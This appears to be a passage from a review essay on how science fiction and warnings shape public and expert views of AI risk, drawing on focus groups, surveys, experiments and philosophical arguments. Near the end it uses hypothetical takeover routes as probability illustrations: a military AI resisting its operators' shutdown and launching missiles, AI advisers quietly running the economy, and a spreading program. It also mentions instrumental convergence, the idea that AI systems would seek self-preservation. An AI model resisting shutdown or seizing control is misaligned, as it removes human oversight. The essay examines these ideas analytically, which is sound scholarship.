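Some of the change may be due to chance differences between two groups of 30, and some to three years of news about AI. The second round ended well before the incidents of 2026, so we don't know whether students in Budapest would still put the danger a century or two away. Sixty university students in one capital can't represent Hungary, and people who are older or have technical training may well think differently. Vicsek and Pinter expect similar patterns elsewhere, partly because the students named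 Hollywood films that people know in most countries, and none mentioned any Hungarian science fiction.

### Films as shorthand

People can mention a film without believing what it depicts. For *Science fiction fears?* (2008), Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales about genetically modified crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Scientists at the time blamed *Frankenstein* for public fear of these technologies, much as some now blame *The Terminator* for fear of AI. Together, the participants named more than 40 books and films.

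Interviewees mostly used science fiction titles as shorthand. "Frankenstein" stood for arrogant scientists who tamper with nature. Issues in Science and Technology's *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, an essay in favour of using science fiction in policy, likewise describes stories as a "collective shorthand" that gives a crowd a shared understanding. But people could use the same shorthand for opposite purposes. One woman, making fun of opponents of GM crops, said that "Franken foods" made her laugh because she pictured monster carrots chasing people down the street.

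Participants usually defended their fears by citing real events, including thalidomide (a drug that caused birth defects), mad cow disease, the nuclear bomb and the secrecy around the invasion of Iraq. A group of Muslim women feared a technology they had seen in science fiction that could identify people on sight, but they attributed this fear to the suspicion Muslims had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

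Nanotechnology worried these people least, even though fiction was often the first thing they could recall about it and sometimes the only thing. They were most uneasy about GM crops, but could hardly think of a story about those, apart from *The Day of the Triffids* and, after some prompting, *Jack and the Beanstalk*. They disliked that large companies such as Monsanto seemed to be imposing the crops on them, and that they would have to eat the result. Three technologies are too few to prove much, and GM crops, unlike nanobots, are food. Still, this is the reverse of what we would expect if science fiction were the main cause of public fear.

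Participants also took the hopeful parts of science fiction more seriously than the frightening parts. They laughed at "grey goo", the idea of tiny robots overrunning the world, but several thought self-parking cars might be next, because *Star Trek* had shown flip phones before anyone could buy one. The students in the Budapest interviews similarly thought moderately good futures were more achievable than bad ones, although they could picture the bad ones more easily.

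Hughes and Kitzinger point out that people like to present themselves as too clever to be fooled by films, so their denials are weak evidence. But only one group in 20 clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members drew their whole idea of human cloning from films. Optimistic mistakes were also common. Participants credited stem cell research with face and limb transplants, which it had not delivered, and the researchers traced such beliefs to hopeful news reports.

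### The stories scholars miss

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020, from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics. They asked which stories about AI were most common and which were missing. Most thought the public hears two extreme stories, one in which AI solves the world's problems as if by magic and one in which it takes everyone's job or ends humanity. The academics mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other work of fiction, followed by HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

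The scholars thought, as the distraction hypothesis holds, that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from what AI already does. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they collected opinions about the stories in circulation and did not measure the stories themselves. They also assumed in their questions that some stories were dominant. Researchers who later counted newspaper articles found extinction and loss of control in only a small share of them, so the scholars were probably right about films but wrong if they meant the news.

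Almost all of them thought that superintelligence belonged in fiction. One computer scientist called the idea that AI could substitute for people "absolute nonsense", because existing systems could do only narrow tasks. That was true of most AI in 2020, but it was a poor guide to the next six years. Another scholar predicted that the future of AI would be "more like Google than like The Terminator". That prediction has held up better, since the most capable systems are software that large companies sell.

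One of the scientists suggested testing stories about AI by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether the plot still makes sense. The same scientist thought the usual Hollywood plots were more about people than about AI. But *2001* does fairly well on this test, since another scientist in the study attributed HAL's murders to a specification error.

The scholars wanted stories about the AI that sorts post, runs supply chains and works on farms, though several admitted that these would be boring. More than half wanted stories about AI as a tool for artists and musicians. They also asked for stories about bias and about people designers seldom consult. Some views of AI do not fit a plot about the end of the world. For example, one participant with very poor eyesight longed for a self-driving car, while their partner hated the idea.

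### What AI researchers read

The people who build AI have read and watched science fiction too. Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. In *What AI researchers read*, they conclude that literature plays a part in what the researchers study, why they chose their career, how they form a community, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they picture the societies their work could lead to.

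*Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of how fiction influenced researchers. One researcher wanted to work on robots because of Asimov's stories and hoped to become a real Susan Calvin. A team working on computer networks already had its research ideas when William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* came out, but the book made them think about a cooler interface. A researcher who worked on computers and emotion had learned about human behaviour from Agatha Christie.

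When the researchers discussed where AI might take society, they talked mostly about science fiction, including Banks's Culture novels. One major British AI centre has named two of its common areas after Asimov and Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon warns that shared books can unite a group but also exclude people who grew up with other stories, especially if most of the favourites are by white British and American men.

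Stories of a novelist's idea turning directly into an invention are rare, according to Dillon, and many are false. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a radio magazine, not in fiction, as is commonly believed. His fictional space elevator did inspire Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, to spend six months with other scientists trying unsuccessfully to design a way of hauling things into space.

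The researchers were describing influences on themselves, often from many years earlier, and people tend to remember their career choices as neater than they were. The studies also didn't interview science fiction readers who went into other careers. A larger survey of another profession has the same weaknesses. *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations* (Stanway, 2022) found that 93% of 239 British astronomers were interested in science fiction and that 69% said it had influenced their career or life choices. These studies make it likely that fiction draws some people into science, but they don't show that a researcher who loves the Culture novels builds a different AI, or is less afraid of superintelligence, than one who has never read them.

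### Would better stories help?

Most of these researchers want new kinds of stories, but they disagree about which kinds. Chubb and colleagues call for realistic stories about the AI that exists, which would give people something besides the Terminator to think with when a bank or a hospital starts to use an algorithm. Writers have produced few such stories. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) points to the lack of machine learning in science fiction over roughly the previous decade. It also asks whether science fiction might be an "especially bad" setting for critical thought about AI. If so, realistic stories may need another genre. They would also need frequent revision. The scholars of 2020 would have called a story realistic if its AI could do only narrow tasks, but that story would have misled its readers within a few years.

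Vicsek and Pinter want stories about AI to be ambitious more than realistic. They call for detailed stories about good societies with AI, including their conflicts and flaws, so that people can argue about which society they want. They recognise that technology companies could use such stories to make their own plans look good, and readers may suspect that Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* does this.

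The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* offered up to $100,000 in prizes for hopeful visions of the future and attracted 144 teams from 44 countries. Each team had to describe a 2045 in which AGI has existed for at least five years and there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes. They also had to write a timeline from 2022, with at least two events per year, and two short accounts of a day in somebody's life. According to Scientific American, one team imagined a central AI that shares out goods fairly, and another imagined people belonging to digital nations without borders.

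The timeline is a good answer to temporal distancing because it makes writers connect the present, year by year, to powerful AI by 2040 at the latest. But the rules also guaranteed a good outcome, and the teams did not have to show that their route was likely. Jones's *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced a follow-up contest for the first episode of a television series set in a future that most people would want. The Future of Life Institute still encourages warnings too. Its *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), a contest for creative work about the risks, drew more than 180 entries.

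The number of entries shows that people will write such stories for a prize, but not that the stories change their readers. On *Imagine a World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast about its worldbuilding contest, one speaker called the exercise "really useful" for getting people to believe that they can build something big and new. That is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion, given on the organiser's own podcast.

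Backcasting is a more structured method, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Vicsek helped run such an exercise in the summer of 2022. According to Corvinus University, 16 Hungarian experts spent several days on the ideal world of 2060 and how to reach it. They described what the researchers call "entangled AI", which would be closely tied to human well-being, nature and justice. So experts with several days and a good facilitator can fill the imagination gap. The students had less than an hour and no such help, and nobody knows whether the experts' vision would mean anything to them.

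Researchers can study whether backcasting has lasting effects. *Backcasting for a sustainable future* examined the effects of environmental exercises seven to ten years after they ended. A similar study of the Hungarian exercise would be due between 2029 and 2032, later than some forecast dates for superintelligence.

The best indirect evidence that hopeful stories help comes from the British focus groups. People who knew cheerful stories about nanotechnology used them readily and took them seriously, so hopeful AI stories might well give people more to say about good AI futures. But the same groups believed in stem cell cures that did not exist, and audiences could become just as credulous about AI. Researchers could test the effect of hopeful stories directly and cheaply by giving half of a group of students a detailed hopeful story and the other half an unrelated one, then asking all of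 them a month later to describe a good future with AI and to say how dangerous they think AI is.

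## Experiments on how people respond to AI stories and warnings

Experimenters avoid the main problem with the surveys by randomly assigning people to read different accounts of AI, instead of letting them choose. They have mostly tested headlines, articles and other short texts, which are much easier to use than films. One of the largest projects tested the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to near-term harms.

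### The distraction hypothesis

The hypothesis is best known from a 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise the editorial's two complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about risk, while people with other views struggle to be heard.

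Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a related point in Lisbon in November 2025. El Louadi quotes her as saying that AI is "already killing us today", and her examples included lost jobs, surveillance and disinformation. Someone could agree with her and still reject the distraction hypothesis, because near-term harms can be terrible even if talk of extinction doesn't cause anyone to neglect them.

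The hypothesis is about cause and effect, and it could be true in some settings and false in others. A newspaper reader can worry about both biased algorithms and extinction, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing may have to choose between them.

### Catastrophe in the headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested readers' reactions in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not later choose ones that fit the results.

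Participants in three of the groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its near-term harms and another about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

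Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes, near-term harms and benefits. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

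| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause near-term harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Near-term harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Near-term harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if headlines had no effect, about three or four of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

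The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Study 3 repeated the measurement with more people, and the rating rose slightly instead. The p-value for that rise (0.45) implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true drop of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be surprising. In Study 1, people who read about catastrophe became more convinced that AI could cause near-term harms, the opposite of distraction, though this effect was weaker in Study 3.

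Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing near-term harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd because the catastrophes included the end of humanity. Perhaps many rated everything near the top of the scale and had no room to rate catastrophes higher, or perhaps few took the catastrophe literally. The likelihood question also misses some concern because it covered only the next ten years. Someone who expects superintelligence in fifteen years could rate a catastrophe as unlikely in that period and still want governments to act now.

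Five headlines, unlike *The Terminator*, have no characters or plot to absorb the reader, and a few minutes of reading can't reproduce cultivation, which takes years. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of risk, since they could rate both nine out of ten, but an hour or a dollar spent on one can't be spent on the other. So the experiments are good evidence that a reader who learns about extinction doesn't stop caring about bias and job losses, but they can't show what editors, donors and legislators do.

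### Money, companies and laws

Swoboda and colleagues examined those institutions by writing out the distraction argument and checking each step. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
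- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The argument then assumes that these effects would distract from the harm AI does today.

The philosophers accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the increase in worry. Executives also had plenty of influence on policy before anyone discussed extinction by AI, and those in industries such as tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers of their products.

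Companies also have commercial reasons to deal with present problems. When Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. We would expect the reverse if talk of extinction had captured his attention. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

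These examples count against the strong hypothesis that existential risk pushes everything else off the agenda, but they don't rule out a weaker version. Swoboda and colleagues chose the cases themselves. They accept that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, which they consider normal for an international meeting. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk, though readers can check the arguments for themselves.

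They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it had held steady or grown. But growth doesn't prove that there was no distraction. Suppose that funding for research on bias rises from $10 million to $12 million while extinction is in the news. If it would otherwise have reached $15 million, the distraction cost $3 million. Nobody knows what the funding would have been if extinction had never come up, and the newspaper counts have the same problem.

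Only some safety measures involve a trade-off between addressing present and future risks. Independent testing of AI models could catch both biased models and dangerous ones. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias from training data might do little to prevent extinction, so a company that puts its engineers on one task has fewer for the other. Researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to groups, but they could ask legislators' aides or charity staff to read one kind of warning or another and then divide a fixed budget. That would come closer to the disputed question than asking people how worried they are.

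### Longer warnings and newer trials

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger warning in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, a set of excerpts from three published articles on AI catastrophes and other severe harms. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. They answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers kept only those who passed a comprehension test.

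Afterwards, participants thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A shift in opinion predicted the answers about society roughly 147,000 times as well as no shift, and the answers about safety testing 37 times as well. On whether AI would replace human workers, no shift predicted the answers seven times as well as a shift. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people would lose control of AI.

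Surprisingly, a packet about catastrophe had a clearer effect on people's general opinion of AI than on their fear of losing control of it. The result for work fits only loosely with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, because the questions were mostly about whether AI would match doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer it to them. Participants could have become more or less afraid of unemployment without changing those answers.

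Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday packet as a side test, to check that one session of reading could change opinions at all. They compared its readers' later answers only with their earlier ones. For safety testing and loss of control, they also asked different questions before and after the reading, so some of the apparent change, or lack of it, may come from the questions. The result for AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem with changed questions.

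Their main experiment tested the effect of wording. Another 718 people read calm explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. Half the versions used human terms, such as how a model "thinks", and half avoided them. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions on 12 of 13 measures, and the result on the other was inconclusive. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that such descriptions influence how people understand AI, and that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of seeing machines as human. They may be right about the long run, but reading one such description doesn't seem to change people's opinions much.

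A talk may be more persuasive than a packet of articles. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on superintelligence. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 audience members rated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average rating rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

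People who had heard little about the subject changed their answers most. Nine of those 15 gave a higher figure after the event and none gave a lower one. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised their figure and two lowered it. But there was no control group, the speaker helped to write the study, and people who go to a talk with that title are hardly typical, as their starting average shows. Some may also have given the answer that seemed polite after an hour with Soares, though 61% of the audience didn't change their answer.

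Experts were just as hard to persuade. For the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned 111 AI professionals and graduate students to read one of four texts. Three were warnings: an essay by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of making AI's aims match ours, Bill Joy's article about dangerous technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

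That is weak evidence that the warnings don't work on experts. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect. About 90% of the people he emailed didn't respond, and those who did may have had unusually firm opinions.

Field found that experts who knew less about safety research worried less. Only 21% of all respondents were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and gain resources. He suggests that some experts have encountered the risk mainly in cartoonish forms such as *The Terminator*. One respondent said the top misconception was that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate people "like many movies". But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which could also explain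 why the less informed experts worried less.

### The warnings people choose

Most of these experiments measured what people think after a warning. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied which warnings would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

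Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

All four researchers work for organisations that campaign on technology or advise campaigners. Two are from the Seismic Foundation, which had already published research on how to mobilise the public about AI. The researchers want stronger rules on AI, including rules to prevent extinction, and they argue that campaigners should win support for these rules by talking about jobs and children, so they have a reason to like the result. But they also think the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious motive to make it look unimportant.

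The method forces people to choose between messages, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not. If people consistently choose warnings about jobs over warnings about extinction, the extinction warnings are unlikely to distract them from jobs. However, the scores are only relative, so the least compelling of the six themes could still move many people. It is also easier to say that a message would make you sign a petition than to sign one. Three messages per theme is a small sample of what a campaigner might say, and a single badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme.

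Trippenbach and colleagues think films are part of the problem. They argue that familiar plots help people picture a loss of control but also put it in the same category as superhero villains, though they didn't test this. Their other evidence comes from Google searches, which they admit are a rough guide to public concern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low except for a peak in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning. Searches for "AI regulation" were very low until August 2025, when news outlets widely reported a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The message test and the search data predate the AI incidents of 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

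### Killer robots and dystopias

Experiments with fiction itself are rarer. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's survey on autonomous weapons found more opposition among people who had seen many science fiction films, and it also contained two experiments. In one, they varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". In the other, they asked half of the 1,000 participants about films before weapons and the other half about films afterwards, to see whether a reminder of *The Terminator* would change answers about the weapons.

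The two political scientists wrote on Good Authority that neither made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had earlier found that support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". The reminder's effect on devoted fans is plausible, because a reminder can only bring to mind films that someone has seen. But subgroup results often fail to replicate.

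When participants explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral and tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter conclude that people fear the weapons more than the label. British focus groups had similarly defended their fears of new technology by citing real events.

A reminder of a film is much weaker than the film itself, though. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues designed a more direct test, in which people watched either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. They argue that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting. If so, a robot film could reassure some viewers.

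Fiction can also change political attitudes that a study doesn't measure. In three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Critics had expected such stories to reduce people's trust in politics, but they did not. The experiments were not about AI, but they are a reason not to read too much into a null result. A film about a machine takeover might not change someone's opinion of AI but still change what she thinks people are justified in doing to a company that builds it.

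### Stories about healthcare AI

Stories can also help people think of dangers they would have missed. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked 45 participants, mostly with technical backgrounds, to list the possible benefits and harms of AI health tools such as stress monitors. One group started their lists right away. Another first read short AI-written stories in which such a tool helped or harmed somebody. A third discussed the stories with AI-simulated experts before making their lists.

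The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types and calculated the Shannon entropy of each group's answers, which measures how widely and evenly the answers are spread across the types. Entropy is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the types named, where *p* is each type's share of the answers. It is 0 if everybody names the same type, 1 if the answers divide equally between two types, 2 for four types and 3 for eight. The maximum for 17 types is about 4.09.

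Raising 2 to the power of the entropy turns it back into a number of types. The last column shows how many equally common types would give the same variety:

| Group | Entropy of harms | Equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| Stories | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13.0 |

In the group without stories, 79% of the answers were about damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy. Only the group that discussed the stories mentioned cultural harms, political harms and violence that technology makes easier. The benefits were also more varied with stories (entropy of 3.24) and with discussion (3.87) than without stories (2.41).

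The sample of forty-five people was small, and two coders who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Participants may also have repeated what they had just read. For example, one of the simulations behind the stories involved a tool that considered a patient's culture when interpreting signs of stress, and a participant later praised the stories for raising "the lack of cultural context". The discussion group also had more time to think, and might have done almost as well by discussing the tools without any stories.

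Entropy also doesn't measure the quality of an answer, so a list of 13 far-fetched harms would score higher than a list of the five that matter. A longer list is still useful to designers looking for problems before a product reaches patients, because they can remove the far-fetched entries later. The stories were about weak AI in plausible products, and many of the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed wanted more stories of that kind. The results give those scholars some support, but they don't show that a story about superintelligence would have the same effect.

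### Making a distant risk feel close

Students in Budapest placed the disasters they knew from films a century or two in the future. Research on other topics suggests that a story can instead make a future event seem closer. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a future event happens to them. In one preregistered experiment, with 1,007 people, the event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites.

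The researchers compared these writers with people who read a professionally written story on the same general subject, and with people who used the system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. They measured how close the risk felt and how much people supported policies to address it. The figures are in standard deviations, so 0.36 means the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the comparison group.

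| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Both risks felt closer by almost the same amount, but policy support rose much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this difference because science funding is more polarising. They also asked different policy questions in the two experiments, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, people can feel that a danger is close without changing their minds about what the government should do.

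People who knew little about science funding responded most strongly, as did the newcomers in the Harvard audience. If this is also true of superintelligence, stories and warnings should affect people somewhat less as the public becomes more familiar with it. They may have had more effect in 2020, when few people had used a capable AI system, than in late 2026.

Researchers could easily try the same method on AI risk. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, argue for more experiments that simulate future technologies and measure how people behave, and think that researchers have avoided them because the results are hard to validate. Nobody can check whether people react to an imaginary superintelligence as they would to a real one. Making a danger feel close also doesn't show that it is likely. Ashkinaze and colleagues' system can write about any event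 a researcher describes, and one of their worked examples is a day when gravity stops working.

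## Arguments about judging risk from stories

A story can make even an impossible event feel close. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much stories can help people judge how likely a danger is.

### Fictional evidence

Years before Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, he noticed that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objected in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Fictional evidence is a story that someone treats, knowingly or not, as if it were an observed case that bears on what will happen. His argument against using it goes roughly like this:

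1. Authors choose events for their effect on an audience, so the events in a story are not a sample of what happens in the world.
2. A story follows a single line of events in full detail, so it can't express how uncertain the future is.
3. People who know a story start thinking from it, even though they know that someone made it up.
4. Where people start largely determines which possibilities they consider.
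5. People who start from stories will therefore tend to consider the wrong possibilities.

The first premise is hard to dispute. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Cameron could have made *The Terminator* whether or not a machine takeover was coming, so the film's existence barely changes the odds of one. A story may be weak evidence if its author was also trying to forecast the future, as Vernor Vinge sometimes was, but then we should look at the author's reasons instead of the plot.

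Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. During a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned a character in one of Vinge's novels who had the most advanced technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was making excuses for a fictional character.

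He illustrates the second premise with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45% probability. A novelist has to specify details, such as the weapon, that a forecaster can leave uncertain.

The third premise is about psychology, so it needs evidence. Yudkowsky points out that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in *Terminator 2*, so audiences clearly didn't take the film as a prophecy. Yet when he asks people to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, they reply, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as if the war had happened on another planet.

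*The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2015) describes an experiment that gives Yudkowsky some support. Participants read stories containing invented facts, then claimed to have known those facts already. But surveys have found little connection between how much science fiction people watch and what they think of AI, so the starting point that fiction provides may affect people's final opinions less than Yudkowsky feared.

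For the fourth premise, Yudkowsky considers how many futures are possible. He treats a claim as detailed as the plot of *The Matrix* as needing 100 bits of evidence. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 100 bits would single out one future from about a million trillion trillion. After 98 bits only four are left, and choosing among them is easy. Nearly all the work is therefore in finding the few futures worth discussing, and anyone who begins by asking whether AIs will keep people in capsules has skipped that work. Journalists used to ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy, when it could easily be like neither.

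Even if all the premises are true, the argument shows only that a film is a bad reason for a belief. Someone who fears AI purely because of *The Terminator* may still be right to fear it.

### Good-story bias and the conjunction fallacy

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate how likely the futures that make a good story are. He calls this good-story bias. He suggests that films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly, without warning and with no other civilisation to replace it, because "it wouldn't be much fun to watch", though this may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat robot warriors.

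Bostrom suggests that people who suspect themselves of this bias should raise their probability estimates for boring futures and lower them for dramatic ones. For AI, this would mean worrying less about a robot army and more about a machine that kills people as a side effect. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policymakers, Eden finds that nearly all the serious writers on superintelligence already do this. They fear an AI indifferent to people, like the one that covers the world in strawberry fields, and dismiss the malevolent kind as fantasy.

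Bostrom thinks the correction might also raise the estimated probability of existential risks as a group. This is less clear, because many safe futures, such as one in which AI does people's accounts for fifty years and nothing goes wrong, would also make boring films. He also doesn't say how large the correction should be, and it doesn't apply to people whose estimates never came from films.

People might also underestimate the chance of human extinction because nobody has experienced it. Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people treat the worst hazard they have experienced as the worst that can happen. For example, once dams have stopped the minor floods, people build on flood plains, and the rare major flood does more damage than before. Films could partly correct this, but only for the kinds of extinction that people like to watch.

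Details also make a story more convincing, although each added detail makes it less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely the same suspension was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy, because the two events can happen together only if the suspension happens. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, as a screenwriter gives the audience a reason for each plot turn.

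### One film and ten routes

Suppose that seven things must happen for the plot of a film like *Terminator 2* to come true. The military builds an AI that learns by itself and gives it control of nuclear missiles. The AI starts to resist its operators, who try too late to shut it down. It fires at Russia, Russia fires back, and machines hunt down the survivors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has a 60% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole plot is then 0.6 to the seventh power, or about 3%, even though each step is more likely than not given the earlier ones.

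But people could also lose control of AI through household robots that forbid everything dangerous, advisers that quietly run the economy, or a program that spreads through computer networks. Suppose there are ten such routes, each as likely as the film's and independent of the others. Each has about a 97% chance of not happening, so there is about a 75% chance that none happens and a 25% chance that at least one does. A critic can therefore be right that *Terminator 2* is implausible even if there is a substantial chance of the danger it depicts, people losing control of AI.

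The result depends heavily on the number chosen for each step:

| Chance of each step | One seven-step plot | At least one of ten independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 60% | 2.8% | 25% |
| 70% | 8.2% | 58% |

Anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and slightly underestimating the probability of each. In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky accuses the statistician Nate Silver of this kind of mistake. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee and gave him a 2% chance, but Trump won the nomination.

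According to a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the main error is to forget that each stage's probability must assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Similarly, a world in which the military has already given an AI control of its missiles is probably a careless one, so the later steps may be more likely there than they seem today. But one surprising nomination doesn't prove that Silver was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

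Listing many routes to an event can just as easily make it look likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that guessing slightly high for each route inflates the total. The routes may also overlap. If all ten routes in the example shared their first five steps and differed only in the last two, the chance of at least one would fall from 25% to about 8%. Real routes to an AI catastrophe do share steps, because most require a very capable AI that people fail to control.

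### Rejecting a claim because it resembles fiction

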